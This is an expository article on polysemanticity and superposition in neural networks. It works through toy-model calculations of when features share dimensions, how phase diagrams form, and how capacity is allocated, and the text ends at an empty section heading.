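# Polysemanticity in neural networks: why less important features share dimensions, and what that does to interpretation

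## Features, neurons and directions

Polysemanticity is the tendency of individual neurons in an artificial neural network to respond to several unrelated things. The term comes from interpretability research, which examines the inside of a trained network to work out how it arrives at its outputs. Neurons are the obvious place to start, but a polysemantic neuron is harder to reason about than one with a single clear meaning. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is that the network represents more properties of its inputs than it has neurons, so some properties have to share neurons.

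A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and usually passes every sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each resulting number is the activation of one neuron. A layer with m neurons therefore turns any input into m activations, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with m axes. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about generating images that strongly activate chosen parts of a vision network, called this the activation space and treated the neurons as its axes. A combination of neurons is another direction in this space. The article reported that random directions often seem interpretable, though less often than the axes do.

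A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French" or "there is a dog in the picture". Its value is zero when the property is absent. No existing definition settles every case. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, including "cat plus car", which looks more like a mixture of two features. The second counts only properties that humans can understand, which excludes a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model has learned but no chemist has noticed. The third, which they preferred, counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to it. They conceded that this is slightly circular. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) still uses the term loosely, for any concept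 or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate in a network's activations. The difficulty disappears in toy models, which are very small networks trained on artificial data, because the experimenters choose the features.

The working assumption in most of this research is that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that an active feature moves the activations along that direction in proportion to its value. With N features, values xᵢ and directions wᵢ, the layer's activation vector is

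h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_N w_N = Σ xᵢwᵢ

If a text is in French, the sum includes the French direction. If it is also a legal contract, the sum includes the contract direction too. Absent features add nothing. Only this addition is linear; detecting that a text is a contract may take a lot of nonlinear computation in earlier layers. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) write the equation for trained networks with an approximation sign, which is safer.

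There are decent reasons to expect networks to store features roughly as directions. A layer begins by taking weighted sums, so it can pick out a feature in one step if the previous layer stored it along a direction, but generally not if it was stored in a more complicated way. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software, gave early evidence, since subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". However, in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues scaled up the activations in one layer of an image classifier without changing their direction. If direction alone carried the meaning, the classification should have stayed the same, but it changed from cougar to cheetah. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong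 claim, that every feature is a clean and universal direction, to be almost certainly false for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but accepts that directions approximate many human-interpretable features well over a useful range.

### A neuron for cats and cars

One of the best-known polysemantic neurons is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, an image classifier that interpretability researchers have often studied. The method in *Feature Visualization* starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step to raise one neuron's activation. This tends to produce a single kind of picture, so the article added a term that rewards differences among images in a batch. For unit 55, the batch showed cats, foxes and cars.

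In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) returned to the same neuron and listed its triggers as cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They concluded that it was not responding to a shared visual element, such as a resemblance between headlights and eyes, because the generated images contain recognisable eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. They also explained that such neurons make the network harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and a researcher cannot consider any of them separately.

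In layer mixed4c of the same network, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars by looking for wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer has no pure car detector. The car feature is instead spread across several neurons that seem to detect mainly dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them again, so difficulty in telling the two apart is unlikely to explain why these neurons respond to both.

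Language models contain similar neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They also trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs activations from a few directions in a large learned set, and used it to isolate a direction for Arabic script. This direction has coefficients of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons. But when they checked the 20 inputs that most activated each neuron, they found only one Arabic example, for one neuron, so someone reading the model neuron by neuron would have missed the feature.

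Estimates of how common polysemanticity is depend on how it is measured. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents describe the texts that most strongly activate a neuron and then cluster the descriptions. They found between 4.5 and 5.5 distinct concepts per neuron on average in the four layers of Llama-3.1-8B they examined, and a little over two in the smaller Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Such figures are probably too high if the measure treats texts that share a word as examples of different concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard polysemanticity scores to a dataset with many ambiguous words. Among the ambiguous inputs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons, about 57% of pairs shared a word form. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven Pythia language models and found that early-layer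 neurons fired on large collections of unrelated word sequences, while some middle-layer neurons looked monosemantic, responding to only one feature, such as the text being Python code. Gurnee and colleagues added that no available method could prove a neuron monosemantic.

### Where the word came from

Linguists call a word polysemous when it has several senses, and the idea of polysemanticity comes partly from research on words. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) studied what the embedding of a word like "tie" contains, since it can mean a garment or a drawn match. Under a simplified model of how text arises, they proved that the word's vector is approximately a weighted average of the vectors its senses would have had as separate words, with each weight equal to the share of occurrences that use that sense. If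 900 of 1,000 occurrences mean the garment and 100 mean the match, the vector is roughly 0.9 times the garment vector plus 0.1 times the match vector. They described the senses as lying in linear superposition and recovered many of them by sparse coding, which approximates each vector as a combination of a few directions. This closely resembles h = Σ xᵢwᵢ, but a word's embedding is one fixed vector that averages over all its uses, whereas a layer's activations change with each input.

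In vision, Black and colleagues credit *Feature Visualization* and a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues as perhaps the first to point out individual neurons with several unrelated meanings. Neuroscientists had long known of something similar, which they called mixed selectivity. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) recall in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that the famous "Jennifer Aniston neuron", a human brain cell that responded to pictures of the actress, also responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow. In 2020, Olah and colleagues put "polysemantic" into a glossary for neural networks and used "superposition" for the way a car feature spreads over dog detectors. They suspected that this saves neurons for more important tasks, and Elhage and colleagues later built toy models to test that suspicion.

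### Rotated directions and overlapping directions

A neuron can be polysemantic even when its layer has enough dimensions to give each feature its own. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a two-neuron layer in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

Suppose the layer stores two features, and suppose first that each lies along its own axis, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). Each neuron then reports one feature. Now turn both directions by 45 degrees, so that w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71). The neurons' activations become

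h₁ = 0.71(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = 0.71(x₁ + x₂)

and both neurons depend on both features. A researcher who looked at either neuron alone would call it polysemantic. But the two directions are still at right angles, and the layer has lost nothing. Adding the activations and multiplying by 0.71 returns x₁ exactly, and subtracting h₁ from h₂ does the same for x₂. The confusion comes entirely from the choice of axes.

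A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so if five features share a plane, some pairs must overlap. If their directions are evenly spaced, like the corners of a regular pentagon, each has a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. Rotation doesn't change these dot products, so no choice of axes lets each feature be read separately from the others.

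Superposition means storing features along overlapping directions from which some decoder can still recover their values. This lets a layer hold more features than it has dimensions. The recovery requirement matters because any number of directions fit in a plane if no decoder has to recover the features' values.

Definitions of superposition differ in borderline cases. Two feature directions 60 degrees apart in a plane overlap. Rotating the plane cannot make them perpendicular, but stretching it as well can. Prieto and colleagues count such a pair as superposition if the feature values can be recovered. Elhage and colleagues do not, because they require that the matrix WᵀW, where the columns of W are the directions, have no inverse, and here it has one. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) traces such disagreements to the seldom-stated choice of which transformed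 versions of a representation to treat as the same. The choice does not matter for five features in two dimensions, where both tests give the same result.

Whether the axes are worth studying depends on the layer. A word embedding has no special axes, because applying any invertible linear map to it and building the inverse map into the next set of weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. An activation function such as ReLU breaks that symmetry by acting on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues call the result a privileged basis. It makes features more likely to align with neurons during training but doesn't guarantee it, and polysemantic neurons can form even in a layer with more neurons than features.

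### Interference, importance and sparsity

The price of overlap is interference, the error in reading one feature that comes from other active features whose directions overlap with it. The simplest way to read feature 1 from the pentagon is to take the dot product of h with w₁, which is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the activations. Numbering the directions in order around the pentagon, the result is

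w₁ · h = x₁ + 0.31(x₂ + x₅) − 0.81(x₃ + x₄)

When only feature 2 is active, with value 1, the readout for feature 1 is 0.31, although feature 1 is absent. When only feature 3 is active, the same readout is −0.81, which a ReLU corrects to zero. Adding a small negative constant before the ReLU can also remove the 0.31, but it makes the readout slightly too low when feature 1 is present.

That trick works only while few features are active at once. A feature's sparsity is 1 − p, where p is the probability that it is active on a given input, so a feature with p = 0.2 is 80% sparse. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the role of sparsity by storing red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red with one third red and no green or blue lands on the same point as a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, so no decoder can distinguish them.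 If at most two of the three primaries may be present, every point corresponds to one colour, but colours that need all three, such as salmon and white, are excluded.

Sparsity lets a network store many more features in high-dimensional spaces. A space with m dimensions has only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that, under reasonable levels of sparsity, one layer can store exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, in a form that later layers can easily read. A network may still leave some features out because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, so each added feature interferes slightly with the others, which may matter more to the task.

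A feature's importance is its weight vᵢ in the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. In a toy model trained to reproduce its input, the loss multiplies each feature's squared error by vᵢ and adds up the results, and the experimenter sets the weights. In a real network, no one specifies the importance of each feature. It depends on how often and how much the feature helps reduce the loss, so researchers have to infer it.

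Elhage and colleagues opened their paper with a small example, five features of unequal importance in a layer with two dimensions. When the features were always active, the trained layer stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not store the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored the four most important features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions along one line. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Importance determined which features were left out in the first two cases, but at 80% sparsity even the most important feature shared its dimension with another.

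When a layer has more features to store than dimensions, some features get a dimension of their own, some share dimensions, and training drops the rest. What happens to a feature depends on both its importance and its sparsity, and in realistic data also on which other features it tends to occur with.

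## Why sharing a dimension can beat dropping a feature

A layer with more features than dimensions makes errors however it is trained. If training drops a feature, the output is wrong whenever that feature is active. If two features share a dimension, the layer keeps both, but they interfere with each other when they are active together. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, we can calculate which option causes more error.

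### The toy model

The input is a list of N numbers, one per feature. Elhage and colleagues generated each number at random and independently of the others. It is zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list to m numbers, where m is smaller than N, by computing

h = Wx

The columns of W are the feature directions, so this is the sum Σ xᵢwᵢ again. The network then tries to rebuild the input from h:

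x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with every feature direction, so the network reads each feature along the direction it used to store it. The bias b adds a constant to each readout. A positive constant lets the network output a dropped feature's average value instead of zero, and a negative constant can remove small amounts of interference from a feature that shares a dimension. The ReLU comes last because a real network applies an activation function when it uses its features.

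Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, weighted by importance and averaged over many inputs:

L = Σ vᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

The directions affect the output only through their dot products, which are the entries of WᵀW. Rotating all the directions together does not change the output, so this model can show how features share dimensions but not which neurons respond to them.

### Why a linear model never shares

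Elhage and colleagues also trained the model without the ReLU. This linear version always kept the m most important features, gave each its own dimension and dropped the rest. Chen, Lau and colleagues point out in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) that the linear problem reduces to principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the few directions along which data varies most.

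The loss shows why. For independent features with equal variance, the linear model's loss is proportional to

Σ vᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ vⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of wᵢ and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. In the first sum, a feature costs vᵢ if the model drops it and nothing if its direction has length 1. Elhage and colleagues call the saving the feature benefit. The second sum is interference. Because it squares the dot products, an overlap of −1 costs just as much as an overlap of +1.

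Suppose a single dimension already holds feature 1, with w₁ = 1, and we add feature 2 with a small weight w₂. The first sum falls by about 2v₂w₂², while the second rises by (v₁ + v₂)w₂². The rise is larger than the fall if feature 1 is more important than feature 2. If the two are equally important, the changes cancel and sharing still gains nothing.

Sparsity doesn't help the linear model either. If all the features become rarer together, both sums shrink by the same factor and the best W stays the same. *Even Smaller Models of Superposition*, an online notebook, shows this for two features with importances of 1 and 0.1. The linear model stored the important feature and set the other to a constant of about 0.5, its average value. When 80% of the values were zero, the model did the same, with a constant closer to zero.

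### Two features in one dimension

Adding the ReLU changes the result. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, in which two independent features are either off (0) or on (1), each with probability p of being on. The layer has one dimension and stores the features as w₁ = +1 and w₂ = −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The readouts are ReLU(h) for feature 1 and ReLU(−h) for feature 2. There are only four possible inputs:

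| Active features | Probability | h | Readout of feature 1 | Readout of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only feature 1 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only feature 2 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | p² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is wrong only in the last row, where the features cancel, the network outputs zero for both, and the squared error is 2. The average squared error from sharing is therefore 2p². If the layer instead stores only feature 1 and always outputs zero for feature 2, the squared error is 1 whenever feature 2 is active, which averages to p. At p = 0.1, the average error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 with dropping. Sharing gives a lower error for any p below one half.

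A dropped feature causes an error every time it appears, with probability p, while a shared feature causes one only when its partner appears too, with probability p². For rare features, p² is much smaller than p, which gives sharing its advantage. This comparison slightly overstates the error from dropping, because a bias can fill in the dropped feature's average value. With that bias, dropping has an expected loss of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at p = 0.1, and sharing with the readouts above is better only when p is below one third.

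Training does produce this arrangement. In *Even Smaller Models of Superposition*, the ReLU model trained on two equally important features with 80% sparsity learned weights of opposite sign, such as 1 and −1. At that sparsity, at least one of the two features is zero on 96% of inputs. With dense data, the same model behaved much like the linear model. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found two pairs of features with nearly opposite directions in a larger trained toy model. The cosines between the paired directions were −0.9998 and −0.9999, where −1 means exactly opposite.

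The ReLU is essential to reading the features back. Each feature contributes half the variance of h, so half of that variance is noise for a linear readout of feature 1. The best linear readout, p + h/2, explains exactly half of the feature's variance, however rare the features are. At p = 0.1, it gives 0.6 when only feature 1 is active and −0.4 when only feature 2 is active, but the correct values are 1 and 0. The ReLU readout explains a share of 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, which is 89% at p = 0.1 and approaches 100% as the features become rarer. Shi and colleagues conclude that a feature can be present even when a linear probe for it scores poorly.

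The same reasoning carries over to larger models. Elhage and colleagues split the loss according to how many features are active at once. For inputs with one active feature, taking its value to be 1, the interference term becomes

Σ vⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)²

If the bias is zero or negative, this is zero for any pair whose overlap is negative. A negative bias can also cancel small positive overlaps. As features become rarer, inputs with a single active feature account for most of what training can improve. With five features that are each active 5% of the time, about 20% of inputs contain exactly one active feature and only about 2% contain more.

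One result shows that the linear model's failure to share dimensions depends on the loss as well as on the missing ReLU. Squared error penalises false alarms, so Roe and Goldstein, in *Alternative Models of Superposition*, removed the ReLU and scored the model only on one target feature per input, ignoring its other outputs. They gave the model 100 features and two dimensions. When they presented each feature alone, the correct output was the largest for 31 of them, even though training had included weak interference from other features on almost every input. They describe this as about 30 hours of work and are not confident in it. A commenter replied that ignoring inactive features makes the task unrealistically easy, since a network must also avoid reading features that aren't there. That objection seems right for a layer whose later stages depend on which features are absent.

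### When one feature matters more

Suppose now that the two on/off features have importances v₁ and v₂, with v₁ the larger. A coincidence still destroys both readouts, so sharing costs (v₁ + v₂)p². Dropping the lesser feature costs v₂p. Sharing is therefore cheaper only if

p < v₂ / (v₁ + v₂)

With equal weights, the threshold is one half, as before. With weights of 9 and 1, sharing is better only if the features are active less than 10% of the time. The threshold is lower because the network gains little from storing the lesser feature, and whenever both features are active, it also loses the important one, which it would otherwise have read perfectly.

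The threshold depends on how the features' values vary. If an active feature can take any value between 0 and 1, as in the trained model, having both features active at once does less damage because h still reflects the difference between their values. This doubles the threshold to 2v₂/(v₁ + v₂), or 20% for weights of 9 and 1. If the model outputs the average value for a dropped feature, the threshold falls to about 17%. In each version, a wider gap in importance means the features must be rarer for sharing to beat dropping.

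*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, states that packing rare or low-importance features into shared dimensions adds less loss. This is true, but a feature's low importance alone doesn't make sharing better than dropping it. If the only feature it could share a dimension with is much more important, dropping it adds even less loss. A partner of similar importance favours sharing.

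This explains the order in which features began to share dimensions when Elhage and colleagues trained a model with 20 features and five dimensions. They gave each feature 0.7 times the importance of the one before it. With dense data, the model represented only the five most important features. As the data became sparser, it stored more features in opposite pairs, starting with the less important ones. The most important features kept their own dimensions until sparsity was high, when every feature shared.

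The on/off rule gives the same order. Feature 6, the most important feature outside the top five, has 0.7 times the weight of feature 5, so these two should share a dimension once p falls below 0.7/1.7, or 41%. Feature 7 would then have to join feature 4, which is better than dropping feature 7 only when p is below 26%. The pairing continues in this way until feature 10 joins feature 1, which should happen only below 4%. The trained model's thresholds will differ, because its features take intermediate values and can share in groups larger than two. A model with 80 features and 20 dimensions, with each feature 0.9 times as important as the one before, behaved like a scaled-up version of the smaller model.

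### Three features in a plane

Two dimensions allow more than opposite pairs. Shi and colleagues take three directions of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees, so that every pair has a dot product of −½. If only feature 1 is active, with value t, the three dot products with h are

t, −t/2 and −t/2

The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero and returns feature 1 exactly, whatever t is. By symmetry, the same is true of the other two features. The layer can recover any feature that is active alone, even though it stores three features in two dimensions.

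If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and h = 0, so no decoder can distinguish this input from an empty one. The error grows with the strength of the features. When exactly two features are fully active, the ReLU readout correctly reports the third as absent but returns ½ for each of the two, because each reduces the other's value. This error comes from the readout. As in the colour example, a better decoder could recover both values if it were designed for inputs with at most two active features.

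An alternative to the triangle gives one feature its own dimension and makes the other two an opposite pair. *Toy Models of Superposition Simplified by Hand* recommends this when one feature matters more than the others, because that feature then has no interference. For on/off features, the loss is (v₂ + v₃)p² with the pair and ½(v₁ + v₂ + v₃)p²(1 + p) with the triangle. When p is small, the triangle has the lower loss if v₁ is less than v₂ + v₃, so an important feature gets its own dimension only if it matters more than the other two combined.

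Layers with many dimensions can handle far more active features at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved this for on/off features and the same ReLU readout, which only has to identify the active features. If the directions are well spread, the readout succeeds with high probability on random inputs that have up to about m/log N active features on average, ignoring constant factors. To guarantee success on every combination, their theorems require the number of active features to stay below roughly the square root of m. This limit is stricter because a few combinations, like the three equal features in the plane, interfere much more than a typical one does.

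### What training finds as sparsity rises

This tradeoff explains the earlier results with five features in two dimensions. When all the features are always active, every shared pair would interfere on every input, so dropping three features causes less error. At 80% sparsity, more than one of the five features is active on only about 26% of inputs, so storing features in opposite pairs becomes worthwhile.

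At 90% sparsity, that share falls to about 8%, which is low enough for the model to store all five features in a pentagon. Unlike the pairs, the pentagon has positive overlap between neighbours, which creates false signals. The model reduces these with a negative bias and lengthens the directions to make up for what the bias subtracts from real signals.

To separate the effect of importance from that of sparsity, Elhage and colleagues returned to two features in one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied p for both features from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They recorded whether the second feature was dropped, shared the dimension or had it to itself. The result is a phase diagram, a map of which outcome occurs at each combination of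 importance and p.

The on/off example gives the same broad pattern. Sharing beats dropping either feature when the second feature's importance relative to the first's is between p/(1 − p) and (1 − p)/p. At p = 0.1, this range runs from 1/9 to 9. Below the range, the layer should drop the second feature, and above it, the first. The range narrows as the features become more common. At p = ½, sharing can only match dropping a feature, and only if the two are equally important. Above p = ½, dropping one feature is always better.

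Elhage and colleagues calculated a similar map for features with values between 0 and 1 by comparing three sets of weights: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). Each set has its own loss curve, and the set with the lowest loss changes abruptly where two curves cross. They call this a first-order phase change. For three features in two dimensions, they compared four candidate arrangements, in which the third feature was dropped, shared a dimension with another feature, or had its own dimension while the other two shared one. They did not include the arrangement in which all three features form a triangle.

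The trained diagrams show the solutions that training reached, which may not be the best possible ones, as Shi and colleagues point out. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact loss for two features in one dimension without a bias. He found another solution, which he called "confused", when the features are common and both important. In this solution, both weights are close to 0.71 and have the same sign, so each readout returns the average of the two features. He also found that the change from a dedicated to a shared dimension can be gradual, which explains a blurry area in the trained diagram. At some settings the loss has two minima, and the better one can be harder for training to reach.

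Chen and colleagues consider six features in two dimensions, in the limit where exactly one feature is active at a time. Arranging five features as a pentagon and leaving out the sixth gives a loss of 0.069, while storing all six as a hexagon gives 0.048. The gradient is zero at both arrangements, so training can stay near the pentagon for a long time before the loss suddenly drops. Someone who stopped training on that plateau would count the sixth feature as dropped, even though storing it gives a lower loss. Elhage and colleagues had similar trouble with two-dimensional layers and often trained many copies to find the one with the lowest loss.

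The boundaries also depend on the model's design. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that replicated the diagrams, found that they look quite different with other activation functions. *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* added a penalty on squared weights, which is a common way to keep a network's weights small. An opposite pair has twice the total squared weight of a single dedicated feature, so the penalty shrank the region where features share. When the features were very rare, a strong penalty left the layer storing nothing. The trained diagram was noisy and matched the calculated one only roughly. The evidence for a general trade-off between dropping and sharing features is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular boundary.

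This tradeoff also appears in much larger toy models. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the ReLU model on N = 10,000 features, each active with probability p, so that about 50 were active at a time. Dropping a feature adds a loss roughly proportional to p, whatever the layer's width m. When every feature is stored, each adds a loss of roughly p²(N/m) log(1/p), up to a constant factor, so sharing adds less loss as the layer gets wider. The two losses are comparable when m is around Np log(1/p), or about 265 dimensions here, again up to a constant factor. As they widened the layer, the fraction of features it stored rose smoothly to 100%, and at every width they tried, the layer stored more features than it had dimensions. In the narrower layers, training still dropped some features entirely, although all 10,000 were equally important and equally common.

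## How importance divides a fixed number of dimensions

The calculations so far compared a few arrangements at a time, such as an opposite pair with a dropped feature. A layer with many features of different importance has too many possible arrangements to compare this way. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the layer's dimensions as a fixed total and works out how to divide it among the features to get the lowest loss.

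### Measuring a feature's share

The capacity of a feature is the fraction of a dimension that it holds:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including feature i itself. The dot product of wᵢ with itself is ‖wᵢ‖², so that term of the sum equals the numerator. The other terms are squares and can't be negative, so the denominator is at least as large as the numerator. The capacity of a stored feature is therefore above 0 and at most 1, and it reaches 1 only when the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others. For a dropped feature the formula gives 0/0, and Scherlis and colleagues set the capacity to 0.

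The arrangements from the previous section, with directions of length 1, have these capacities:

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite pair | 1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 | 1 |
| Triangle | 2 | 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 | 2 |
| Pentagon | 2 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Two features 60 degrees apart | 2 | 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5 | 1.6 |

Features can also split a dimension unevenly. If w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.5 on the same line, the first feature has a capacity of 0.8 and the second 0.2. Rotating all the feature vectors together, or lengthening them all by the same factor, doesn't change their capacities.

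The capacities in a layer add up to at most m, its number of dimensions. They add up to less than m in the last row of the table. When they add up to exactly m, the layer is saturated.

Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity feature dimensionality. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Cᵢ is also the share of the variance of xᵢ that the simple readout wᵢ · h explains. For an opposite pair this share is one half, although the ReLU readout explains much more when the features are rare. Shi and colleagues therefore caution that capacity describes how the directions are laid out and doesn't determine how accurately a given decoder can read them.

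### The marginal-benefit rule

If giving a feature more capacity never raises the loss, the best allocation uses all the capacity. The total is then m, and one feature can gain capacity only if another loses it. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) observed that trained ReLU toy models do use all their capacity.

The marginal benefit of capacity for feature i is how much the loss falls per unit of extra capacity, −∂L/∂Cᵢ. Many sets of directions have the same capacities, so L here is the lowest loss any of them achieves.

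Take two features that both have capacities strictly between 0 and 1, with marginal benefits of 5 and 3. Moving 0.01 of a dimension from the second to the first lowers the loss by about 0.05 and raises it by about 0.03. The original allocation was therefore not the best one. The same argument applies to any two such features with unequal marginal benefits, so at the best allocation all features that share must have the same marginal benefit. Call this common value the threshold, T. Each feature then falls into one of three cases:

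- a dropped feature has Cᵢ = 0, and −∂L/∂Cᵢ is at most T even there;
- a shared feature has a capacity between 0 and 1 at which −∂L/∂Cᵢ = T;
- a dedicated feature has Cᵢ = 1, and −∂L/∂Cᵢ is still at least T.

A feature with its own dimension may be worth much more than the threshold, but it cannot hold more than one dimension, so the rest go to other features. The threshold is the value at which the capacities of all the features add up to m, the number of dimensions in the layer. It therefore depends on how much the other features are worth, and it falls if the layer gets wider.

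This reasoning depends very little on the formula for capacity. Scherlis and colleagues needed to assume only that more capacity never raises the loss and that, for each allocation within the limits, some set of directions achieves it. They proved the second assumption for their definition of capacity.

Whether features share a dimension under this rule depends on how a feature's marginal benefit changes as its capacity grows. Suppose two identical features split one dimension equally. Their marginal benefits are equal, so the split satisfies the rule. Now move a tenth of the dimension from one feature to the other. With diminishing returns, the transfer raises the loss because the added capacity helps one feature less than the missing capacity hurts the other, so the equal split was the best choice. With increasing returns, the transfer lowers the loss, and a second transfer lowers it even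 more. The equal split is then the worst division, and the loss is lowest when one feature has the whole dimension and the other has none.

Features share dimensions when returns are diminishing, but when returns are increasing, each feature either gets its own dimension or is dropped. If returns are constant and equal for several features, every way of dividing the dimensions among them is equally good.

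### A model with an exact solution

Applying the rule requires a loss that can be written in terms of capacities. Scherlis and colleagues obtained one by replacing the ReLU with a square. Their model has to compute

y = Σ vᵢxᵢ²

a single number that adds up the squares of N features, each multiplied by its importance. The model has m neurons, fewer than N. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the features and squares it, and the output is the total of these squares plus a constant:

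ỹ = h₁² + h₂² + … + h_m² + b, with h = Wx

The model could match y exactly if it had N neurons, one for each feature, but with fewer it can only approximate y. The ReLU toy model stores and reconstructs features, whereas these neurons have to carry out a computation, with a few polysemantic neurons standing in for a larger number of monosemantic ones. Importance also has a slightly different meaning here. It is a feature's coefficient in the target, and dropping the feature adds a loss proportional to the square of that coefficient.

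Since h = Σ xᵢwᵢ, multiplying out the squares gives

ỹ = Σ nᵢxᵢ² + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)xᵢxⱼ + b

where nᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² and the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. The first sum has the same form as the target, and it is exactly right if nᵢ = vᵢ for every feature. The second consists of products of different features, which the target doesn't contain. Scherlis and colleagues call these "hallucinated" correlations, because the output varies with xᵢxⱼ although the correct answer does not.

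For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and with the best choice of b, the average squared error is

L = (k − 1) Σ (nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The first sum is the error in the true correlations, and the second is the error from the hallucinated ones. The number k is the kurtosis of a feature, the average of xᵢ⁴ when the feature has mean 0 and variance 1. It is large for a quantity that is usually close to zero and occasionally far from it. The variance of xᵢ² is k − 1, while the variance of xᵢxⱼ is 1 regardless of k. As k increases, errors in the coefficients of the squares therefore matter more relative to the hallucinated products.

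The definition of capacity turns the second sum into something simpler. It implies that the squared dot products of wᵢ with all the directions, including itself, add up to nᵢ²/Cᵢ. Leaving out the dot product with itself gives

L = (k − 1) Σ (nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (nᵢ²/Cᵢ − nᵢ²)

Each term now concerns a single feature, and the interference from all the others enters only through Cᵢ. The marginal benefit of capacity is 2nᵢ²/Cᵢ². It is never negative, so the best allocation saturates the layer. For a given capacity, the squared length with the lowest loss is

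nᵢ = (k − 1)vᵢ / (k − 3 + 2/Cᵢ)

Suppose a feature has importance 1 and an ideal nᵢ of 1. If k = 9, half a dimension is enough for nᵢ to reach 0.8. The marginal benefit of capacity falls from 32 near zero capacity to about 5 at half a dimension and 2 at a full dimension, so the first part of a dimension achieves most of what a whole one would.

If k = 1.8, half a dimension brings nᵢ only to 0.29, because a longer direction would cause too much interference. The marginal benefit starts at 0.32, rises to 0.65 at half a dimension and again ends at 2, so returns increase. At k = 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution, the marginal benefit is 2 throughout, so this is the boundary between increasing and diminishing returns.

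All features that share must have the same marginal benefit, so they must have the same ratio nᵢ/Cᵢ. Write λ for this ratio; the threshold T is then 2λ². Substituting nᵢ = λCᵢ into the formula for the squared length and solving for the capacity gives, for k above 3,

Cᵢ = ((k − 1)/(k − 3)) · vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3)

with any result below 0 replaced by 0 and any result above 1 by 1. The value of λ follows from the condition that the capacities add up to m. A feature is dedicated if its importance is at least λ and dropped if its importance is at most 2λ/(k − 1). Between these two values it shares, and within that range its capacity rises in a straight line with its importance.

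The upper limit is (k − 1)/2 times the lower one, so at k = 9, features that share dimensions can differ in importance by at most a factor of 4. As k falls toward 3, the range shrinks to nothing. When k is 3 or less, the m most important features take all the dimensions.

### How sparsity raises kurtosis

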